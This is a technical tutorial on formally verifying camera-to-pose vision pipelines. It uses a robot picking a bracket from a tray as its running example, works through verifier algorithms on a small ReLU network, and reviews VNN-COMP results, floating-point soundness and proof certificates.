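# Formal verification of multi-stage vision pipelines under realistic perturbations

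## What a vision pipeline is and what it means to verify one

A vision pipeline is a chain of stages that turns a camera image into a quantity a machine can act on, such as the position and orientation of an object. Some stages are neural networks, which learn their parameters from training data, and others are hand-written code. Formally verifying a pipeline means trying to prove mathematically that its final answer stays within a stated tolerance for every image in a stated set, such as all versions of one photograph in which the scene is slightly brighter or darker. Engineers want such proofs for machines that can hurt people when they misjudge where something is. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods*, mention automatic landing, autonomous driving and robot-assisted surgery.

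### From pixels to a grasp

A robot arm has to pick a metal bracket out of a tray. A camera above the tray takes an image of 1920 by 1200 pixels. A first neural network, the detector, draws a box around the bracket. Ordinary code cuts out the box and shrinks it to the next network's input size, perhaps 64 by 64 pixels. This second network locates keypoints, which are marked points on the object (here corners and screw holes) whose 3D positions the engineer knows from a model of the part. Its output for each keypoint is a heatmap, a grid of scores in which a high score means that the keypoint is probably at that pixel. The next stage finds the position of the highest score in each heatmap. The last stage pairs these 2D positions with the known 3D points and computes the bracket's 6D pose, which consists of three position coordinates and three rotation angles relative to the camera. The arm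 then closes its gripper at that pose.

The final computation has the name Perspective-n-Point, or PnP, and it rests on the pinhole model of a camera. Let $\mathbf{p}_k$ be the 3D position of keypoint $k$ on the object. A rotation $\mathbf{R}$ and a translation $\mathbf{t}$ carry it into the camera's coordinates, $(X_k, Y_k, Z_k) = \mathbf{R}\mathbf{p}_k + \mathbf{t}$, where $Z_k$ is the point's depth in front of the camera. The keypoint then appears in the image at the pixel

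$$(u_k, v_k) = \left( F\,\frac{X_k}{Z_k} + c_x,\;\; F\,\frac{Y_k}{Z_k} + c_y \right).$$

Here $F$ is the focal length in pixels and $(c_x, c_y)$ is the image centre. Luo and colleagues state the same relation in matrix form. PnP runs the formula backwards. It searches for the rotation and translation under which the known 3D points, projected into the image, land as close as possible to the predicted keypoints, where "close" means the smallest sum of squared distances. (Luo and colleagues write the sum before dividing by the depth, which gives distant points more weight but leaves the idea alone.)

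Pixel errors of similar size can have unequal effects on a position estimate. For example, with a focal length of 800 pixels, two keypoints 10 cm apart on a bracket half a metre away appear 160 pixels apart. Shifting both keypoints one pixel to the right moves the estimated position sideways by about 0.6 mm, while widening the gap by one pixel changes the estimated distance by about 3 mm.

### The three parts of a verification problem

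Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, put the problem into a form that most later work shares. It has a model $\mathbf{f}$, an input set $\mathcal{X}$ and an output specification $\mathcal{Y}$, and the claim to prove is

$$\mathbf{x} \in \mathcal{X} \;\Rightarrow\; \mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) \in \mathcal{Y}.$$

The simplest model is a classifier, a network that computes one score per label and returns the label with the highest score. For an image $\mathbf{x}_0$ with correct label $i^*$, the two sets are

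$$\mathcal{X} = \{\mathbf{x} : \|\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{x}_0\|_\infty \le \epsilon\}, \qquad \mathcal{Y} = \{\mathbf{y} : y_{i^*} > y_j \text{ for all } j \neq i^*\}.$$

The input set is a pixel-wise norm ball. It contains every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than $\epsilon$, and each pixel can vary independently. Verifying the pipeline over this set proves local robustness, meaning that the output stays acceptable for all allowed changes to one given image.

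A pose has no winning label, so the specification needs a tolerance instead. Luo and colleagues set one for each axis:

$$|\mathbf{r}(\hat{\mathbf{R}}) - \mathbf{r}(\mathbf{R})| \le \boldsymbol{\epsilon}_r, \qquad |\hat{\mathbf{t}} - \mathbf{t}| \le \boldsymbol{\epsilon}_t \qquad \text{for every image in } \mathcal{X}.$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{R}}, \hat{\mathbf{t}}$ is the pose the pipeline computes from the altered image, $\mathbf{R}, \mathbf{t}$ is a reference pose, and $\mathbf{r}$ converts a rotation into three angles. For the bracket, the engineer might allow errors of up to 2 mm sideways, 7 mm in depth and 3° about each axis. The model $\mathbf{f}$ is now the whole chain from image to pose, including PnP.

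What a proof establishes depends on where the reference comes from. Luo and colleagues compute theirs from the true keypoints of the original photograph, so a proof also shows that the pipeline is accurate on that photograph. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, require only that the label match the network's output for the unaltered image. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of certifiable networks, points out that under such a definition, a certificate for a confidently wrong answer guarantees that the answer stays wrong for nearby inputs.

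### What a verdict is worth

A verifier is a program that attempts the proof and returns one of three verdicts: verified, violated or unknown. It is sound if it never declares a false property verified, and complete if it verifies every true property, given enough time. Soundness is essential because without it, a "verified" verdict doesn't guarantee that the property holds. Completeness takes a lot of computation, so many verifiers give it up for speed by working with an over-approximation, a set that contains every value the network can reach and possibly others that it cannot.

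*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) works through a network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs between 0 and 1, two hidden values $h_1 = \max(0, x_1 + x_2)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$, and the output $h_1 + h_2$. The first hidden value can reach 2 and the second can reach 1, but never at the same input, and the true maximum of the output is 2. The over-approximation in the example gives a range from 0 to 3. This analysis therefore cannot prove that the output stays below 2.5, although the property is true, and the result should be reported as "unknown".

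A verification method that is sound on paper must also be implemented soundly in software. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) show that earlier certifier implementations were unsound in ways an attacker could exploit, and that some relied on numerical approximations that do not guarantee soundness. Le and Cao cite a benchmark that targets floating-point rounding errors, on which 3% of the tools' verdicts were wrong.

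The lecture slides *Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Control Systems* (Liu, 2023) describe testing as evaluation on samples and verification as mathematical proof. A test can refute the claim by finding one bad image in $\mathcal{X}$, but passing it establishes the claim only for the images tried. An adversarial attack is a test in which an algorithm searches the input set for an image that breaks the specification, usually by following the network's gradients. It tends to find failures that random sampling misses, but if it finds none, a failure may still exist.

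Researchers therefore usually report a verified rate. Among test cases where the unaltered image already meets the tolerance, this is the share for which the verifier completes a proof. If the verifier is sound, the rate is a lower bound on the share of cases that are truly robust, and tests and attacks give an upper bound. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) points out that nobody can observe how many robust cases an incomplete verifier has missed. Researchers can only narrow the gap between the two bounds by improving each of them.

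### Why proofs of the stages may not join up

Separate proofs for each stage verify the whole pipeline as long as each proof covers the whole output set established by the previous one. If the first proof places the output of stage one in a set $\mathcal{Y}_1$, and the second covers stage two for inputs in $\mathcal{X}_2$, then $\mathcal{Y}_1$ must lie inside $\mathcal{X}_2$.

This example uses only the bracket's two keypoints from before, which are 10 cm apart and half a metre from the camera. Stage one predicts their horizontal positions, and a proof shows that each prediction stays within 2 pixels of the true position under the allowed lighting changes. Stage two computes the distance to the bracket as $80/s$ metres, where $s$ is the gap between the two predictions in pixels. A second proof shows that if each prediction is within 1 pixel of the true position, the computed distance is accurate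 to within 7 mm, the tolerance for the grasp.

| How the predictions move | Gap (pixels) | Computed distance (mm) | Error (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 2 pixels to the right | 160 | 500.0 | 0 |
| Each 1 pixel outwards | 162 | 493.8 | 6.2 |
| Each 1 pixel inwards | 158 | 506.3 | 6.3 |
| Each 2 pixels outwards | 164 | 487.8 | 12.2 |
| Each 2 pixels inwards | 156 | 512.8 | 12.8 |

Two valid proofs that each prediction is within 2 pixels don't guarantee that the pipeline meets its tolerance, because the lighting can drive the predictions apart. Even if the lighting always shifts both predictions by the same amount in the same direction, so that the computed distance is exactly right, the two proofs can't establish this, because the 2-pixel bounds also allow the predictions to move apart.

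Redoing the second proof for 2-pixel errors makes the combined proof valid, with a guaranteed error bound of 13 mm. That bound is too loose for the grasp, and much of it may be overestimate. The real error could be zero if the keypoints move together, and the 2-pixel bound may itself come from over-approximating a network whose error never exceeds 1 pixel. The next stage must still be verified for the full 13 mm. If a gripper controller has been verified only for distance errors up to 10 mm, its proof no longer applies, even if nothing is wrong with the machine. Longer pipelines have more of these connections between stages, and some are harder to handle. For example, a small shift in the detector's box changes nearly every pixel of the crop.

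Luo and Liu (2026), in *From Decoupled to Coupled*, measured part of this loss on a network that finds 23 keypoints on parked aircraft. At one fairly tight tolerance, with a small object added to the background, an earlier method that gives each keypoint a separate error allowance verified 0 of 190 photographs. Their joint method, which limits the combined effect of all the keypoint errors on the pose, verified 136. Random sampling, at 100 images per photograph, found no violation in any of the 190. Luo and Liu attribute the remaining gap to over-approximation, which is plausible, though sampling cannot rule out real failures in a few of the other 54. At half that tolerance, only 97 of the 200 original photographs qualified for the test, and the joint method verified 10 of them.

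### From single networks to whole systems

*Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2018) was an early attempt to verify image networks against realistic changes. Kouvaros and Lomuscio studied convolutional networks, then the usual kind for images, and asked whether a classifier keeps its answer when the picture shifts or changes in scale, brightness or contrast. They argued that norm balls, which contain every image within a set distance of the original, are the wrong input set for this. In their example, a brightened handwritten digit is further from the original than a copy full of random noise (17.16 against 16.02, by largest pixel change). Any ball that includes the brightened digit therefore also includes the noisy copy, whose correct label is much less clear.

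Kouvaros and Lomuscio treat the transformation as extra layers in front of the network and translate the combined network into a mixed-integer linear program, a system of linear constraints in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. The program has a solution exactly when some allowed transformation changes the label, so the method is sound and, given unlimited time, complete. They tested it on a network of 1,481 nodes that recognised handwritten digits with 93% accuracy, using 100 correctly classified digits and a limit of 200 seconds each. For shifts of up to one pixel in each direction, the solver reached an answer on only 5 images and found none of them robust. In no experiment did it prove more than 7 of the 100 robust. The reported counts are not quite consistent, because an image that is robust over a range of scale factors must also be robust over any narrower range inside it,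 yet the results list 7 robust images for shrinking by factors of 2 to 9 and none for factors of 2 to 3, where the solver settled 97 of the 100. The general finding that the network is brittle probably still holds.

That work concerned a classifier in isolation. In 2023 Kouvaros, Lomuscio and others moved on to aircraft keypoints but, as Luo and colleagues note, left out PnP. Luo and colleagues then stated the requirement on the pose itself, making it a property of the whole system, and derived from it what the network must satisfy. Researchers in control engineering started instead from the safety of the moving machine, and their work often relies on an assumption about perception. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026) observes that run-time safety methods assume a bounded perception error instead of deriving the bound. In the toy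 example, that amounts to proving stage two and assuming the 2-pixel bound.

### The images outside the neighbourhoods

*Perception with Guarantees* (2026) states that local robustness is still the only property that anyone can verify for learned detectors and pose estimators. This limit is severe because a verifier that succeeds on 200 photographs has covered only the neighbourhoods around those photographs, and a new view of the tray will almost certainly fall outside all of them. Liu gives the example of a network that recognises pandas. The available tools prove robustness around sampled panda images, but the user cares about all panda images.

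*Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the neighbourhoods that matter in use have no formal characterisation, so researchers verify those around a test set instead. How well these represent the rest depends on the data. Le and Cao trained ten networks that differed only in their random seed, verified each on 100 images, and checked whether the networks that did well on the first 50 also did well on the other 50. The correlation was at least 96.6% for handwritten digits but fell as low as 31.1% for photographs of frost on Mars.

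Global robustness compares the network's outputs on all pairs of nearby inputs, not only those around chosen inputs, so it would remove the dependence on a test set. However, it is far harder to prove. Athavale and colleagues raised the size of network that could be verified from 15 neurons to layers of 500, but their networks took at most 561 numbers as input, while a colour crop of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288.

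## Choosing a verifier and knowing what it can handle

Most of a typical image network is linear. Convolutions, fully connected layers and average pooling all compute weighted sums, which are easy to maximize over a box of inputs by setting each input to its upper bound if its weight is positive and its lower bound if its weight is negative. The difficulty comes from the functions between these layers, above all ReLU, $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Verification algorithms differ mainly in how they treat ReLU.

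A network small enough for hand calculation is enough to compare them. It is the one from Athavale and colleagues' example, with a wider input set:

$$z_1 = x_1 + x_2, \quad z_2 = x_1 - x_2, \quad y = \text{ReLU}(z_1) + \text{ReLU}(z_2), \quad x_1, x_2 \in [-1, 1].$$

The property to prove is $y \le 2.5$. It is true, since the maximum of $y$ is 2, which it reaches whenever $x_1 = 1$.

### Intervals and linear bounds

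Interval propagation computes a lower and an upper bound on each neuron's value, layer by layer. Here $z_1$ and $z_2$ both lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU output lies between 0 and 2, and $y$ lies between 0 and 4. Since 4 exceeds 2.5, the verdict is "unknown". This takes about as much computation as running the network twice, so it is practical for networks of almost any size. As with the narrower input set, the result is loose because it ignores that the two neurons share their inputs. In a deep network, this looseness compounds from layer to layer.

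Linear relaxation keeps track of the shared inputs. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, set out the usual recipe. If the range of $z$ has a negative lower end $l$ and a positive upper end $u$, then ReLU lies between two straight lines:

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \text{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

If the range doesn't cross zero, ReLU is itself a straight line there and needs no approximation. In the example $l = -2$ and $u = 2$, so the upper line is $z/2 + 1$. Substituting backwards from the output to the inputs gives

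$$y \;\le\; \frac{z_1}{2} + 1 + \frac{z_2}{2} + 1 \;=\; x_1 + 2 \;\le\; 3.$$

The $x_2$ terms cancel, and this is the information that intervals lose. The bound is still too high to prove the property.

CROWN is the best-known family of methods of this kind. Its refinement α-CROWN tunes the slopes $\alpha$ by gradient ascent. In the example, $\alpha$ affects only the lower bound on $y$, which is 0 for $\alpha = 0$ and −2 for $\alpha = 1$. In deeper networks it also affects upper bounds, because a negative weight turns the lower bound of one neuron into an upper bound for the next. The method must run a backward pass for every layer whose ranges it needs, but graphics processors (GPUs) do this well.

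No choice of slopes brings the bound below 3 here. This limit is called the convex relaxation barrier. Bounds that treat each neuron separately leave a gap even when each is as tight as possible, but a bound on several neurons together can close it. In the example, $\text{ReLU}(z_1) + \text{ReLU}(z_2) \le 2$ is such a bound and settles the property at once. Finding these bounds in a real network takes a lot of computation, so Shmuel and Katz use rules of thumb to pick a few neurons and compute them only for those. With their addition, the verifier Marabou solved 49% more problems on fully connected classifiers of handwritten digits than it did alone, in 17% less time.

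### Zonotopes and star sets

A zonotope describes a set by a centre plus several noise terms, each of which varies independently between −1 and 1. The inputs of the example become $x_1 = e_1$ and $x_2 = e_2$, and linear layers introduce no error, so $z_1 = e_1 + e_2$ and $z_2 = e_1 - e_2$. ReLU needs a band between two parallel lines, and a new noise term represents the position within the band:

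$$\text{ReLU}(z_1) = \frac{z_1}{2} + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{e_3}{2}, \qquad \text{ReLU}(z_2) = \frac{z_2}{2} + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{e_4}{2}.$$

The sum is $y = e_1 + 1 + e_3/2 + e_4/2$, which ranges from −1 to 3. The upper bound matches the linear relaxation, but the lower bound is looser than the interval result, since $y$ is never negative.

Zonotope analysis needs only a forward pass, but every ReLU whose input could be positive or negative adds a noise term that the analysis must track through all later layers. If every pixel can vary, the bracket crop starts with 12,288 noise terms.

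A star set is a zonotope with linear constraints on its noise terms. The constraint "$z_1$ is negative" fits into a star set exactly, so a verifier can split a star set at a ReLU without over-approximation. Finding the range of a neuron then requires solving a linear program, which is slower than adding up coefficients.

### Exact encodings

Exact methods describe the network without any over-approximation and leave the search to a general-purpose solver. One option is the mixed-integer linear program (MILP), which Kouvaros and Lomuscio used for their digit classifier. For each ReLU of undecided sign it has an extra unknown $a$ that must be 0 or 1. Writing $h$ for the ReLU's output, the constraints are

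$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le u\,a, \qquad h \le z - l\,(1 - a).$$

The constraints force $h = z$ when $a = 1$ and $h = 0$ when $a = 0$. In the example, a solver finds a maximum of exactly 2. If $a$ could also take fractional values, the largest $h$ would be $z/2 + 1$ and the maximum would go back up to 3. Restricting $a$ to whole numbers accounts for both the extra precision and the extra computation.

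The other option is satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which expresses the problem as a logical formula containing arithmetic. The formula describes a violation, so a solution is a counterexample, and proving that no solution exists verifies the property. For the first neuron, the formula includes "either $z_1 \ge 0$ and $h_1 = z_1$, or $z_1 < 0$ and $h_1 = 0$", and it includes the same condition for the second. The violation is $h_1 + h_2 > 2.5$. The solver first tries $z_1 < 0$. Then $h_2$ alone would have to exceed 2.5, which is impossible, so the solver records that the first neuron must be active. The same reasoning applies to the second. With both active, $y = 2x_1$, which is at most 2, so no violation exists.

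The solver can reuse the conflicts it learns in this way. Finding the largest tolerable change to an image requires a long series of similar queries about one network. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) carry the learned conflicts from one query to the next. This is sound as long as the new query only narrows the input set or the set of violating outputs. They report speedups of up to 1.9 times.

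Neither encoding escapes the underlying problem. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, and $k$ neurons of undecided sign allow up to $2^k$ combinations.

### Branch and bound

The leading tools combine a cheap bound with case splitting. The verifier first computes a bound. If the bound is good enough, the proof is finished. If not, the verifier checks whether the input behind the bad bound really violates the property. When it doesn't, the alarm was false, and the verifier splits the problem in two and repeats the procedure on each part. For the example, with linear relaxation as the cheap bound, the search runs like this:

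| Part of the input set | Upper bound on $y$ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 3 | False alarm, split on the sign of $z_1$ |
| $z_1 < 0$ | 2 | Proved |
| $z_1 \ge 0$ | 3 | False alarm, split on the sign of $z_2$ |
| $z_1 \ge 0$ and $z_2 < 0$ | 2 | Proved |
| $z_1 \ge 0$ and $z_2 \ge 0$ | 2 | Proved |

The second false alarm comes from the input $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, where the relaxation allows an output of 3 but the network outputs 2. Five bound calculations complete the proof. β-CROWN builds the sign constraints into the bound propagation, so a GPU can process many parts at once without a separate solver.

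Search order matters when the property is false, because one counterexample ends the search. In *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025) first search the parts that seem most likely to contain a counterexample, judging by how far the bound falls short of proving the property and how often the part has been split. On 690 problems, they measured speedups of up to 25 times for handwritten digits and up to 80 times for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The speedup was greatest for false properties, since a proof has to cover every part whatever the order.

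A verifier can also split the inputs instead of the neurons. If it cuts the range of $x_2$ into four strips of width 0.5, even plain intervals prove the property, with a bound of exactly 2.5 on each strip. This is practical with two inputs, but cutting each of 12,288 inputs just once would produce $2^{12288}$ parts. PyRAT's developers therefore split inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks. Input splitting is still practical for images if the change has few parameters. A brightness shift has only one, so a network with the shift built in as an extra layer has a single input.

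### Layers that cause trouble

Max pooling, which keeps the largest value in a small window, is the easiest case. Since $\max(a, b) = b + \text{ReLU}(a - b)$, every method that handles ReLU also handles max pooling, though a window of four values adds three ReLUs.

Softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The function is curved, so an MILP cannot represent it exactly, and verifiers have to enclose it between linear bounds and split the ranges if the bounds are too loose. But a softmax at the end of a classifier doesn't change which score is largest, so the engineer can delete it before verification.

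Attention, the central operation of transformer networks, contains a softmax and multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the image. Such products are hard to bound. If $a$ lies between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic also puts $a \times a$ between −1 and 1, although a square is never negative. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the report on a yearly contest between verifiers, gives an idea of what is feasible. Its vision transformers have two or three layers, at most 76,000 parameters and an accuracy of about 60% on CIFAR-10. Their designers also replaced layer normalisation, which divides by a quantity that depends on the image, with batch normalisation, whose constants are fixed after training.

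Resizing an image by a fixed factor is linear, because each output pixel is a weighted average of input pixels. In a pipeline, however, the crop usually depends on the detector's output, so the weights and the pixels they apply to change with the image. Some tools reject such operations. Agate, a newcomer to the 2026 contest, could not process slices whose size depends on the input. Another benchmark came from a database system in which one network chooses which second network to run. Its proposers found this switch inconvenient or impossible to verify, so they trained a single larger network to replace both the first network and the ones it chose from.

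Argmax, which returns the position of the largest score, jumps between values, so it has no useful linear bounds. The standard remedy is to replace it with comparisons between scores in the output specification. Suppose the peak of a 64-by-64 heatmap must stay within two pixels of a reference position, horizontally and vertically. This requirement fails exactly when any of the 4,071 scores outside that 5-by-5 block is at least as high as every one of the 25 scores inside it. The contest's file format can express this condition as an "or" of "and"s, but the verifier must rule out thousands of alternatives.

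### Five tools

The table compares five tools that matter for vision work. "Unknown" includes running out of time.

| Tool | Input sets | Layers and functions | When it may answer "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Boxes and other norm balls | Fully connected, convolutional, residual and recurrent layers, pooling, transformers, many curved functions | When time runs out (complete for ReLU networks) |
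| Marabou | Sets defined by linear inequalities | Mainly piecewise-linear functions such as ReLU and absolute value | When time runs out |
| NNV | Star sets | Fully connected, convolutional, recurrent, segmentation and graph networks | When the over-approximation is too loose and exact analysis is too slow |
| CORA | Boxes and zonotopes | Fully connected and convolutional networks, controllers in a feedback loop | When splitting does not finish in time |
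| ModelVerification.jl | Boxes, zonotopes, convex hulls of images | Fully connected, convolutional and residual networks | Depends on the method the user selects |

Residual networks have connections that skip over layers. α,β-CROWN needs a licence for the commercial solver Gurobi on some problems, and NNV and CORA run in MATLAB. ModelVerification.jl, a Julia toolbox from Liu's group at Carnegie Mellon University, collects several methods behind one interface. Neither it nor Marabou entered the contest in 2025 or 2026, so the rankings don't measure their speed.

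The input set can determine which verifiers are usable, before speed matters. A convex hull of images consists of all weighted averages of a few images, with non-negative weights that sum to one. It is a star set because the conditions on the weights are linear. A tool that accepts only boxes can still handle the hull of two images if the engineer puts a linear layer in front of the network whose only input is the mixing weight, a number between 0 and 1. With three or more images, the weights no longer form a box.

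NNV also has a mode based on conformal prediction, a statistical technique. This mode works better on large networks and inputs, but its guarantee is only probabilistic, so anyone who reports an NNV result should say which mode produced it.

### What the competition measures

The VNN-COMP contest gives every tool the same networks and properties and a choice of equally priced rented machines. A correct "verified" or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, an unknown earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100.

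Seven tools completed the 2025 evaluation. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranks α,β-CROWN first on the main track with 1,567 points, ahead of NeuralSAT (1,430), PyRAT (1,228), CORA (987) and NNV (796). In 2026, with thirteen tools and 24 benchmarks on the main track, α,β-CROWN won again with 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points, followed by Vibecheck (2,279), PyRAT (1,814), NeuralSAT (1,726), NNV (1,150) and CORA (1,056). In both years the best performers used linear bounds and branch and bound on GPUs.

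α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 main-track cases in 2026, or 94%. That figure flatters the state of vision work, because almost a third of the cases come from one sentence-classification benchmark with about 4,000 parameters and 30 inputs per network. The image networks are larger:

| Vision benchmark | Numbers per image | Parameters | Cases in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA (digits, house numbers, photographs) | 784 or 3,072 | 0.6 to 1.1 million | 180 |
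| Vision transformers | 3,072 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 3,072 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 |
| TinyImageNet (photographs, 200 classes) | 9,408 | 3.6 million | 200 |
| Traffic signs | 2,700 to 12,288 | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 |
| VGG-16 (photographs) | 150,528 | 138 million | 18 |

The VGG-16 entry is less impressive than it looks, because only a single pixel varies in some of its cases. The contest also includes a simplified version of the YOLO object detector, with a much smaller backbone than the original.

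On CIFAR-100, with a limit of 100 seconds per case, α,β-CROWN proved 127 cases, found counterexamples for 33 and left 40 open. NNV proved 93. CORA's team entered this benchmark, but CORA is missing from the results, which under the organisers' rule means it timed out on every case. On the CORA benchmark, the winner left 28 of 180 cases open, and on a new benchmark of networks trained to be easy to verify, it left 22 of 60 open. These three image benchmarks make up 13% of the main-track cases and 43% of those that α,β-CROWN did not solve.

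An engineer can choose the network as well as the verifier. Certified training adjusts a network during training so that its bounds stay tight. For one such network on CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of up to 2/255, Ladner and colleagues list an accuracy of 83.5% and a certified accuracy of 66.0%. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust. The figures drop to 57.2% and 35.5% at 8/255, and on TinyImageNet, whose images are close in size to the bracket crop, they are 41.2% and 27.8% for changes of only 1/255. Even on these networks, 5% of 60,000 proof attempts ran for more than 1,000 seconds. The new benchmark's 60 cases are deliberately harder than average, so the winner's 63% on them understates how often verification succeeds on such networks.

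Much of the leading verifiers' performance comes from branch and bound. One entrant, SuperSimple, runs an adversarial attack and then CROWN and α-CROWN without any splitting. It came within five cases of the winners on the CORA benchmark. On CIFAR-100, where the benchmark's designers had removed the images that basic CROWN could already verify, it found all 33 counterexamples but proved no properties. Across the main track it solved 1,551 cases, just under half of the winner's total. Its developer meant it as a guide to what non-experts can expect, and its results seem a sensible starting estimate for a robotics team without a verification specialist to tune the settings.

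Rankings also don't show how tools with similar scores differ in the cases they solve. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV*, a thesis chapter that uses NNV to mean neural network verification in general, found that the top verifiers complement each other. In the 2022 contest, nnenum solved many cases that PeregriNN did not, and vice versa. Running two sound verifiers on the cases that matter can therefore increase the verified rate without losing rigour.

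However, a "solved" case has not always been proved. SobolBox samples inputs, refines the extremes by local optimisation and reports "verified" if the outputs it has found stay within the limits. Its developer calls these verdicts unsound. In 2025 the organisers still accepted 1,122 of them, more than they accepted from PyRAT, which uses real proofs. Only 55 of SobolBox's answers counted as wrong under the strictest rule for counterexamples. An unproven "verified" answer scores the same as a proof unless another tool finds a valid counterexample.

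### Rounding errors

Verification theory assumes exact arithmetic on real numbers, but computers round their results. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 1. Different processors may add the same terms in different orders, so the same network can produce slightly different outputs on two machines.

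In the 2025 contest, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated the property on one machine and satisfied it on another. They therefore scored the contest twice, once strictly and once with a tolerance of one millionth when checking the violation. With the tolerance, 382 of SobolBox's "verified" verdicts changed from right to wrong, as did 19 of NNV's, 18 of CORA's, 12 of NeuralSAT's and 2 of PyRAT's. None of α,β-CROWN's verdicts changed.

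Those proofs may still have been correct. Ladner and colleagues point out that a tolerance changes the property being checked, so one tool can be right about the original property while another has a valid counterexample to the relaxed one. For 2026, they required a counterexample's input to lie exactly within the input set, and they recomputed its output with one fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a program that executes networks stored in a standard file format. A counterexample that misses the output condition by up to 0.0001 still earns full points but can't overturn another tool's proof. They concede that results for borderline cases may still differ on other software.

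In practice, an engineer needs to know how much margin the proof has. In the worked example, splitting on the neurons gives a bound of 2 against a limit of 2.5, and no plausible rounding error closes that gap. The proof with four strips gives a bound of exactly 2.5, which leaves no margin. Branch and bound tends to produce thin margins because it stops splitting as soon as a part meets the limit. Proving a slightly stricter property than the one required is an easy safeguard, provided that the extra margin exceeds the deployed network's rounding error. Verifiers can also protect their own calculations from rounding error by rounding every upper bound up and every lower bound down. PyRAT can run on both CPUs and GPUs, but as of 2026 its developers claim floating-point soundness only on CPUs.

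### Bugs and proof certificates

Verifiers, like any software, can have bugs. The organisers of the 2026 contest recorded 955 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for Agate, 94 for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and one each for CORA and α,β-CROWN. These counts include both harmless and dangerous failures. Agate's developer blames a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples, which loses points but doesn't lead the verifier to certify anything false. A false "verified" result is far worse, and it can be detected only if somebody knows the right answer.

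Soundness benchmarks test verifiers on problems whose answers are already known. SoundnessBench contains networks with hidden counterexamples that standard attacks rarely find. Every case in the 2025 version had one, so any "verified" verdict probably indicated a bug. SAT ReLU consists of 100 logic puzzles translated into small networks, half with a solution and half without. Ordinary benchmarks can be poor tests of soundness. The vision transformer benchmark excluded nearly all images for which an attack succeeded, which removed most of the opportunities to catch an unsound verifier.

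Vibecheck, which the AI coding tool Claude Code wrote for its developers over two months, makes the issue more pressing. It reached 97% of the winner's score with no recorded errors. This is somewhat reassuring, but an error could be recorded only if somebody was able to expose it.

Misreading the property is a subtler bug. The first version of VNN-LIB, the contest's specification language, had no well-defined syntax. Each team wrote its own parser, and the tools accepted slightly different inputs. Version 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and ready-made parsers.

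Proof certificates reduce the need to trust the verifier. For a ReLU network, a certificate can consist of the tree of splits and, for each final part, the multipliers that combine the linear inequalities into a contradiction. In the part of the example where both neurons are active, $y = 2x_1$. Multiplying $x_1 \le 1$ by 2 gives $y \le 2$, which contradicts $y > 2.5$. A checker only has to confirm that the parts cover all the sign combinations and that the arithmetic is right. It can be a short program that uses exact fractions, which also keeps the verifier's rounding errors out of the proof. The certificate grows with the number of parts, so the hardest proofs have the longest certificates. Both contest reports list mandatory proofs for "verified" verdicts as a longer-term goal. Tobler and colleagues instead formally verified the certifier program itself.

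### The model in the file and the model on the robot

Even a flawless certificate applies only to the network in the file that the verifier read, and the deployed network may differ from it for reasons unrelated to rounding. Designers simplified several of the contest's networks, such as the transformers with batch normalisation, to make them verifiable. A proof about a simplified network does not carry over to the original.

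For the bracket-picking robot, problems are most likely to arise in the last step before installation. If an engineer verifies the keypoint network and then compresses its weights to 8 bits for the robot's processor, the compression changes the function, perhaps by far more than the proof's margin. The code that crops and resizes the image is usually outside the verified file, and a different interpolation method in that code can produce inputs outside the verified set. The engineer needs to verify the compressed network, include the resizing as an extra linear layer, and compare the file's outputs with the robot's on a set of real images.

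## Describing changes in lighting, blur, weather and occlusion

Even if the verified file matches the robot's software exactly, the camera may produce images outside the input set. For example, when a cloud passes over the skylight above the tray, nearly every pixel of the bracket's image darkens at once. The input set has to include the darkened image, but it should include few images that could never occur, because a wrong answer on even one of them makes the proof fail.

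### Why norm balls fit physical change badly

Kouvaros and Lomuscio's objection to norm balls also applies at the tray. If a lamp brightens the bracket crop by 20 of the 255 grey levels, almost all the images in the smallest ball around the original that contains the brighter image look like the original with speckle added. Cameras produce some speckle, from heat in the sensor or from low light, but that speckle is random, and a verifier has to account for the pattern that harms the network most.

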